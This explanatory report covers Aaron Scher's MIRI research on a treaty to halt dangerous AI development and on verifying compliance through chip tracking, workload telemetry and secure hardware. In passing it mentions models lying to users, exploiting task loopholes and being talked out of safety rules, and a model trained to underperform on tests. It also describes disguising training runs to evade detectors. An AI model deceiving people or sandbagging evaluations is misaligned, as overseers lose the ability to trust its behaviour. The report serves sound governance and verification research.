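# Aaron Scher on Verifying an International Halt to Dangerous AI Development

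## The case for a halt and the agreement Scher helped draft

Aaron Scher is a researcher on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. He studies international coordination, particularly how rival governments could verify each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Aaron Scher* page, he joined the team in July 2024 after earning a psychology degree and doing some independent research on AI alignment.

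Later in 2024 he and Lisa Thiergart wrote a report on verification mechanisms, the tools one state could use to detect another's violations. In May 2025 he and his colleague Peter Barnett published a research agenda that argued for an international halt to dangerous AI development. In November 2025 Scher, David Abecassis, Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the text of a model treaty to bring about such a halt. A 2026 paper of his covers the verification of the treaty's limits on AI research, which he had already called a weak point.

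A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, done on specialized AI chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them running at half speed a little over three weeks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue goals that people would want it to pursue.

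### The argument for stopping

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) starts from the belief that companies are on course to build ASI before anyone knows how to align it, and that human extinction is the default result. The November treaty paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives some reasons. Engineers don't write a model's behavior line by line. Training sets billions of weights that nobody can read, so nobody can edit them to give the model a particular goal. Companies also fail at much easier versions of the problem. Their models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and outsiders can still talk them out of their safety rules. Scher and his three co-authors acknowledge that they don't fully defend the claim about alignment in the paper,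 so it offers little to persuade readers who think alignment is going well.

Scher and his co-authors have a second argument for readers who are unsure. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, they write, because the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, given AI that outperforms humans at everything. Most respondents therefore gave a lower number, but by the same reasoning even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. A weakness of the comparison is that it treats a halt as safe. They do list its downsides: lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaked secrets, damage to industry and markets, and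 some opportunities for authoritarian misuse. They judge all of this smaller than the risk of racing. They may well be right, but they don't estimate how much risk the halt itself would carry.

The proposed halt covers every country, with the United States and China at its center, because developers elsewhere could otherwise catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together and left everyone else free to continue, the next competitor would probably draw level within a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from ASI.

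The May 2025 agenda set this option beside three others. In "Off Switch and Halt", governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and later use them. In the "US National Project", Washington races to advanced AI and tries to control everyone else's. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement of private companies under little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", states keep each other's projects slow by threatening to wreck them, which only works if security is loose enough for rivals to see in and tight enough to keep terrorists out. Barnett and Scher rated the dangers of each:

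| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the authors' judgments, and the low figure for war assumes that governments have agreed to the halt and intend to keep it.

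That assumption rests on a premise Scher (2025) stated most clearly in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, he said, whereas a misaligned ASI kills its owner along with everybody else. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both believe this, neither gains by cheating, and verification mostly has to ease suspicion. If one of them comes to believe that its own engineers can keep ASI under control, ASI looks like the greatest strategic prize in history, and the same treaty has to hold against a determined cheat. The treaty paper notes that people who don't worry about misalignment may still want a halt to protect jobs or stability, but a government with only those motives would be a much less reliable partner.

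### The terms of the draft

The US and China make up the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus and which other powers may join. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, works under the Council to track chips, coordinate inspections and keep the definitions current. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

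The agreement's main rule bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For runs between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many with weights that anyone could download. No government can recall those weights, so the agreement instead limits further training of models that predate it to 10^23 FLOP. The Technical Body can make exceptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars. Any other training beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build ASI, whatever its purpose.

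Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can count FLOP. They put the Strict Threshold slightly below the frontier of the time to leave a buffer (training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). The Monitored Threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, and models of that size had so far looked harmless. Monitoring training between the two thresholds also lets the Technical Body notice progress that the bans fail to prevent. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses.

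A 10^24 training run is only narrowly below DeepSeek-V3, and better training methods could soon close the gap. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 10^24 run could do in a year what previously took 3 × 10^24, enough to match DeepSeek-V3. A December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* raised the possibility that the rate for catching up with existing abilities is closer to sixtyfold. The same run would then match what previously took about 6 × 10^25, well above the 10^25 mark that GPT-4 was the first model to cross. To account for these gains, the draft also restricts research into better training methods and allows its thresholds to be changed.

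The thresholds would have little effect if chips went untracked, so members must put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring and accept checks on its use. The agreement restricts exports for the same reason. Members can normally sell AI chips to one another, but the Technical Body tracks each sale. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another member, requires the Council's consensus, because chips become obsolete in a few years, while a factory could supply a state long after it quit the treaty. There is a presumption against selling chips or chip-making equipment to non-members.

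States that stay out therefore lose access to new hardware, and their existing chips wear out. In a November 2025 post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposed adding inducements to join, such as access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries. Members could also refuse to import AI services from outsiders, so that companies there can't profit by cutting corners. The team concedes that research by outsiders could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with little computing power many years. That seems plausible for a small country starting from scratch, but less so if experienced researchers move there, which is why the team also wants travel restrictions and the threat of arrest for people who take banned research abroad.

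Enforcement escalates from trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans to what the draft calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence of an ASI project, inside or outside the coalition, may take such action. That member must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate. As evidence that states will take this kind of action, the drafters cite Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Two months after the air strikes, Scher said he didn't think anyone yet knew how effective they had been.

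Under the consensus rule, a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) needs the approval of the whole Council. As long as the Council has only two members, China and the US can each veto an inspection on their own territory, and presumably each can block a formal finding against itself. Protective Actions need no prior vote, and both countries continue to gather their own intelligence. So the draft sets out a procedure with several steps for a small state, but relies on spying and deterrence between the two superpowers. This makes inspections weakest where the stakes are highest, though perhaps no treaty between the two could do better.

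A state may withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let the US and China shut off each other's clusters, but do not include them in the agreement.

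The agreement has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, consensus among experts that the methods would work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build ASI carefully. Scher and colleagues leave the details open. They also don't resolve how alignment researchers could build a convincing record on systems more capable than any the treaty lets them train, though exceptions for safety work might help a little.

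The authors don't expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix sketches a path, which they offer as a hypothetical and not a recommendation. The US and China would first make a joint declaration and begin counting their own chips. Confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, then joint tests of verification methods, and finally the treaty. An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against steps that merely keep open the option of a later shutdown, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. This advice is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 agenda, which favored building the option first.

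### Objections and replies

Scher argues against waiting until the danger is closer, which many people who accept the danger would prefer. He compares it to driving toward a cliff in fog, where you know you are getting nearer but not where the edge is. Stopping early would also leave inspectors with less to police. As long as no existing model is dangerous, a treaty can ban large training runs and let people go on using the models they have. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can do much of AI research by itself, inspectors must also police inference by checking what people use their models for. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models fell short of that. By July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies had written, in a statement reprinted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 467*, that those companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research". A treaty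 that restricts only training may therefore soon not be enough.

Scher and colleagues allow that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders could always end a long halt early. Unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would also take years to deal with. This reasoning is sensible, but every extra year also gives a secret project more time and allows algorithms to improve further.

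Scher and his co-authors concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds ASI despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. The paper gives leaders no rule for choosing. Because a false alarm could end the halt as surely as a real violation, a verification system has to let honest states prove they are complying as well as catch cheats.

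A different objection is that AI could do the alignment research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team had this aim, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team has worked on it since. The treaty paper replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build before it is solved. The plan therefore requires an AI that is capable enough to help and still either aligned or controllable. The paper considers this unlikely, though it grants that the plan might work in the hands of developers far more cautious than today's. The question deserves about a page more than the paper gives it. Clark describes an Anthropic experiment that offers at least some evidence that such an AI is possible. AI agents made progress on supervising more capable systems, provided a human researcher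 first pointed them in good directions. This result makes the plan harder to dismiss outright, although helping with one research problem is far short of certifying a superintelligence.

### Political will in 2026

In 2025 the drafters wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The conference version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in July 2026 kept that sentence but added that tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI replies that it is often true that a policy lacks political will "right up until it suddenly isn't," and that a crisis or a near miss could change things quickly. It is hard to refute this argument or to base a plan on it.

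On June 4, 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reported that the company would slow down only if other frontier labs verifiably did the same. Within days, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

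On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but added that it concerns future coordination and does not ask anyone to slow down now. The signers want what the May 2025 agenda calls the Off Switch, but have not asked for the Halt.

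Still, they gave the same reason as Scher. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with independent verification, because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

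None of this binds a government. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. On April 30, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the need for international cooperation and said, as quoted in a MIRI newsletter, that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the US Senate. The employees addressed their request to the US government, which would have a veto and one of the two seats on the Executive Council under Scher's draft.

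## Finding and tracking AI chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might track each other's chips, assuming that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on searches for data centers, the buildings that house the chips, mainly because they think a government could hide a data center large enough to be worrying.

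A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centers worldwide could already supply more than 10 megawatts each. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would hold 100,000, and developers can link separate sites to train a single model (distributed training). Google has already trained some of its Gemini models across several data centers. Even if splitting up the chips made a training run 30 percent more expensive, a government could easily afford it. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

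Such a search would also find mostly data centers that aren't used mainly for AI. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data-center power went to other work. Some data centers run classified networks, and no government wants foreigners to visit those sites.

Chip production is much easier to watch. Fewer than 20 plants made the leading AI chips in 2024. In the 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues add that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception they mention is China's emerging domestic industry.

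### Inspectors, registers and cameras

The low-tech way to track AI chips uses existing technology. Each country declares the sites that house its chips, counts the chips and lists them in a registry, which it updates whenever a chip is sold or moved. Foreign inspectors visit the sites and check the identifiers of a random sample of the listed chips. If a site had secretly removed a tenth of its chips, a check of 50 would miss the removal about one time in 200. Between visits, cameras watch the racks and joint teams monitor the exits. Inspectors count new chips at the factory, and each company that handles a chip documents every handover until it reaches its data center.

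Finding and tracking AI chips requires foreign inspectors inside data centers and chip plants, which is a lot to ask, though they don't need to see anybody's code. Governments accepted similar inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile plants and x-ray some of the vehicles that came out.

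Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the registry, the inspections and the cameras could each be ready in under a year. They estimated up to two years for the monitored exits and one to three years for the record of handovers.

The first count of chips is the weak point, because a random sample reveals chips missing from the declared stock but not chips that a country never declared. Millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. A lost chip is also hard to find, since it looks like other computer hardware from a distance.

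Progress since then has been modest. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export rules. This would help against smuggling but falls far short of a registry. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, was still urging governments to identify chip stockpiles at home and abroad.

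### Chips that prove their location

The high-tech alternative replaces most visits with an exchange of messages. A server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delay. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

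The location result is imprecise, but Scher and Thiergart see some advantage in that, because a government might let a rival learn a chip's region but not its address. Once the chips are in place, the method needs an internet connection but no inspectors. Both sides have to trust that nobody built a secret weakness into the design.

A 2024 estimate put the wait for location checks at two to four years. A separate secure processor, fitted beside existing chips in a tamper-proof case, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installing it would still require finding the existing chips.

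This method works only if the chip's private key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place while the chip is used somewhere else. The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would be safe from a capable government that had the chip.

As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip security of this kind, and they expected it to take another two to five years. Rahman wrote in 2026 that current hardware lacked location checks and that they could not be added to many types of chip already in use. A check also gives no information for any period when the owner has switched it off. Barnett wants governments to require location checks in the next generation of chips, and to require chips to stop working if their location can't be verified.

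### Chips already sold

Scher and colleagues reject the simpler option of tracking only new chips and letting the old ones wear out, because the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips. Production grows so quickly that old chips would soon make up a small share of the total, but a hidden cluster that can train a dangerous model is just as dangerous when the rest of the world has ten times as many chips. They also reject voluntary registration. Some owners would refuse, and even if nobody did, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

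The draft therefore gives each member 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The member must submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any listed chips. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. Large data centers can stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

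Appendix D of the draft lists methods for finding these clusters. Owners must report their clusters, and investigators compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. Satellites and electricity data are used to find large sites, which inspectors then visit. Governments can also offer to buy chips or subsidize the electricity of owners who come forward. Police can pose as buyers and sellers to break up smuggling networks, and officials can interview the technicians who build data centers.

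The size of the cluster determines which of these work. The table gives the drafters' estimates of how quickly a cluster could exceed 10^24 FLOP, the draft's threshold for banning training, when officials should have it registered, and how much satellites and inspections help one country check another.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Satellites | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
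| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1 day | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |

The order is sensible, since the fastest clusters are also the easiest to find. But the timetable allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s, while the treaty requires all of them within 120 days. If the drafters' estimates are right, many members would miss the legal deadline without cheating. Since each side is looking for signs of bad faith, it could mistake these delays for violations.

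Smuggled chips are even harder to find because they leave fewer records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

### The 16-chip limit

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would come near the limit. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The drafters think clusters of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those under 100 to be hard to find.

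The limit is supposed to make a forbidden run impractically slow on hardware that nobody monitors. The drafters' estimates for 16 H100s, about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but less precise, with the chips running at half their top speed. A more cautious calculation, which is not in the draft, assumes 400 trillion operations a second per chip, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

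- 16 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second = 6.4 × 10^15 a second
- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

On either estimate, one small cluster can do a training run that should have had approval, and could do a banned one given enough time. The drafters accept this because they think a run of that size on so few chips poses little risk with the methods of 2025, though better methods would change that. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to find shrinks at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. The limit therefore can't last without the draft's restrictions on research.

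### Many small sites

The limit also depends on small clusters being unable to work together usefully. The draft forbids linking them for this purpose, but the ban only helps if violations can be detected. Rahman, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, built a simulation to test how much training a developer could do across sites that each stay within the 16-chip limit and communicate over ordinary internet connections.

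Rahman found that about $1.6 million of hardware could exceed 10^24 FLOP, $31 million could exceed 10^25, and $3.8 billion could exceed 10^26, the highest threshold in any current law. He estimates that the 10^26 distributed run would produce a model only as good as one from a centralized run of about 2 × 10^25, which is roughly what GPT-4 took and still about twenty times the draft's limit. Distributed training is less efficient because each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies drift apart between the times the sites combine their changes, which wastes some of the work. The limited memory at each site also restricts the size of the model.

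The simulation allows a training run to last up to two years. Beyond a certain length, a run will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, methods and funding. Rahman calculates this limit as 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I), where the three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty, he assumes rates of 6, 50 and 3 percent, which raise it to about two years. A halt therefore makes a slow secret run more worthwhile by slowing everyone else down. He chose these rates after corresponding with the drafters, and the 50 percent rate implies that a good deal of software progress would continue despite a research ban.

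His largest cases go far beyond anything anyone has tried. The biggest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and he based his main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. The $3.8 billion figure could therefore be well off. The result for 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in Scher's draft, needs much less extrapolation.

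Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed, so that a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would need registration. MIRI adopted the change in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), estimating that it would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper puts the added cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25. The change doesn't affect his figures for 10^24 or 10^26, because the hardware in those cases already fits within the new limit. The change is useful, but the April post's claim that it closes the loophole is too optimistic.

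He also recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and scrutiny of large hardware purchases. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since encryption hides the content and the volume looks ordinary. Inspections may work better than one would expect from their number, because evidence at one site can expose the others. Under their last arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year.

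Rahman judges a registry and whistleblower rewards highly effective against private groups, but he gives no measure that rating against a government. He thinks the measures together would still expose a secret state program, which is plausible for the biggest runs. His 10^26 case involves about 4,700 sites, all of which need equipment, electricity and technicians. His 10^24 case involves only two sites, so there would be few people to report it and little spending to trace.

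### Hidden chips in member states

Governments that sign the treaty could still cheat, a risk MIRI addressed in a November 2025 post, *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement*. The team expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. At the factory, inspectors could count components at each stage of production and make sure that defective parts are actually discarded. If a member still couldn't satisfy the others that it was complying, the team expects leaders who fear extinction to demand more intrusive checks and threaten to destroy the member's AI hardware if it refuses.

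The post includes a guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. This number should fall as chips wear out, though the team knows of no good estimate of how fast. They think the remainder would probably be too small to be a major concern, but say this is hard to predict.

That seems optimistic. By the drafters' figures, 10,000 H100s in one place could pass the training limit in just over a day, and Rahman's 10^26 run uses about 75,000. But the missing chips would presumably have many owners, and a government would have to gather or link them without anyone noticing. The argument that a covert project would fail therefore depends less on counting chips accurately than on catching the people who try to use them.

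Barnett argues that counting AI chips will get harder the longer governments wait. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centers, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more countries and smaller buyers. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips or put them in military sites they won't open to inspectors. He thinks leaders with enough political will could still bring hidden stockpiles back under monitoring, but that widespread ownership might be impossible to reverse. New chips remain much easier to track, as long as only a few factories make them.

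He recommends that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers now and steer those buyers toward renting chips in large data centers. Like Scher, he would rather act early than wait for a warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. But preparing for a treaty also alerts anyone who wants to hide chips. Scher and colleagues see the same problem with registering clusters in phases, since each delay gives a state more time to set up secret data centers.

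## Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a country's chips are still need to check whether any of them are training a forbidden model. Training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at the hardware. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. Inspectors first set aside chips that couldn't support a large training run, such as ordinary processors and most gaming chips. The operator of each remaining site then has to show how it used its chips' time. The site passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

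The larger the site, the more complete its records must be. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP in a month. The draft agreement bans training above 10^24, so to rule out a banned run, the operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of the chip-hours in a month, and more than 99 percent over a year. Honest records may not be that exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP that actually used 1.5 × 10^25. The agreement would ban a run that large, but a 50 percent discrepancy across many small permitted runs could also hide a banned one.

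### Re-running declared work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a log of the code, data and settings for each training run, with copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors re-run a few short segments in a data center that both governments trust and check the results against the log. This takes far fewer chips than the original run. The only information to leave the data center could be whether the log is accurate, or answers to agreed questions about the model's design and training data. Everything else would stay secret.

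Building such a data center is the hard part. It would handle code and weights that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Each side would also need confidence that no company in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a method that doesn't need a jointly trusted computer. Devices called network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, each side would re-run the work on computers it trusts, and the two sides would cross-check the results. The inspected country would still have to let its rival's hardware process its secrets.

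A re-run also has to give the same result as the original. Language models often choose words partly at random, and chips can round numbers differently when they add them in a different order, so an honest operator's output may not match exactly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this variation during inference. The more exactly inspectors can reproduce the output, the harder it is for a cheating operator to pass off a discrepancy as noise.

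Governments could skip all this and let inspectors read the code as it runs. This needs no new technology, but it exposes the most.

### Recognizing training from power and memory use

Inspectors could instead measure a chip's power draw or memory use, which would reveal much less about a country's secrets. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that such measurements would catch a government determined to cheat. If training used 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference used 20 percent, the government could slow its training to 20 percent so that it looked like inference. The training would then need twice as many chips or twice as much time, which the government might accept.

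Experiments in 2026 were more encouraging. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they then invented disguises for training runs and retrained the classifier to detect them. In the last round they designed disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked, and some escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of these, the classifier detected between 43 and 87 percent of the disguises it hadn't seen. Training spread over several chips is the more relevant case, since large runs need many chips, and it was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent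 of it.

All of this assumes the readings are genuine. The operator's own software reports them, so a government could replay readings from an approved job while its chips did something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power caused by the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights.

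The hardest disguise to detect in both studies mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of the weights and so has shorter updates. A classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had not trained on this disguise detected 48 to 88 percent of cases. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent. Their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and a government could easily tolerate a slowdown at the lower end of that range.

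Scher and Thiergart suggested a stricter test. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, watch the chips do approved work and record the power draw as a signature. Afterwards they would monitor only the power draw, and ask to see the code again if it stopped matching the signature. A cheater would then have to imitate the power draw of one particular job, which is harder than making training look roughly like inference. Kimpson (2026) tried this on one H200 with a small language model in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The check detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among approved inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would set off more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

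The original recording is a bigger weakness. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold. The check then missed all of the best-hidden training, and it raised none of the false alarms on approved work that might have revealed the problem. Inspectors therefore have to be sure what the chips are doing during that recording. Scher and Thiergart had warned that inspectors might struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running.

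A meter on a whole data center would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that it would detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step, and 13 percent of runs that used it escaped detection for a full day. In small experiments, this disguise required at least 93 percent more computing for the same result. They call this expensive, but Scher and Thiergart thought a government might accept about a doubling in cost. Energy storage between the meter and the chips could also smooth the signal, and data centers may install it anyway to protect the power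 grid. Inspectors would then need another meter closer to the chips.

### Secure hardware

A secure processor that could prove a chip's location could also monitor or restrict what the chip does. Researchers call this design a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). Its tamper-proof case could destroy the chip if anyone broke in. The processor could count operations, save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the operator's log, or block programs that inspectors haven't approved. It could also encrypt the chip's messages so that only certain other chips can read them, or stop the chip when a license expires.

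The parties would program what a FlexHEG reveals, and an international body could change the program later. If the protection were good enough, inspectors wouldn't need to know where the chips were. It would also make the readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study much harder to forge. But both governments would have to trust the processor and the case, and someone would have to manufacture them in huge numbers. A device that can switch off a rival's chips also gives a lot of power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

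Secure hardware could also help one country test another's AI model and confirm that it is the one actually in use. Otherwise a developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved, can calculate a hash of the model. The hash is a short string that would change if anyone altered the weights or code. The chip signs the hash, and inspectors compare it with the hash of the model in use. Neither side has to see the other's weights or test questions. In 2024 Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 at a time and didn't protect against advanced physical attacks. Even if the hashes match, the test results could be misleading, because a developer could train the real model to underperform on the test.

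### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart found it especially promising to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because this requires neither new chips nor access to code. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Inference needs far fewer chips, because copies of a finished model can answer questions without communicating with each other. A site could therefore divide its chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between them. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables and switches. If a pod can't exchange enough data to join a large run, gaps in its records matter much less.

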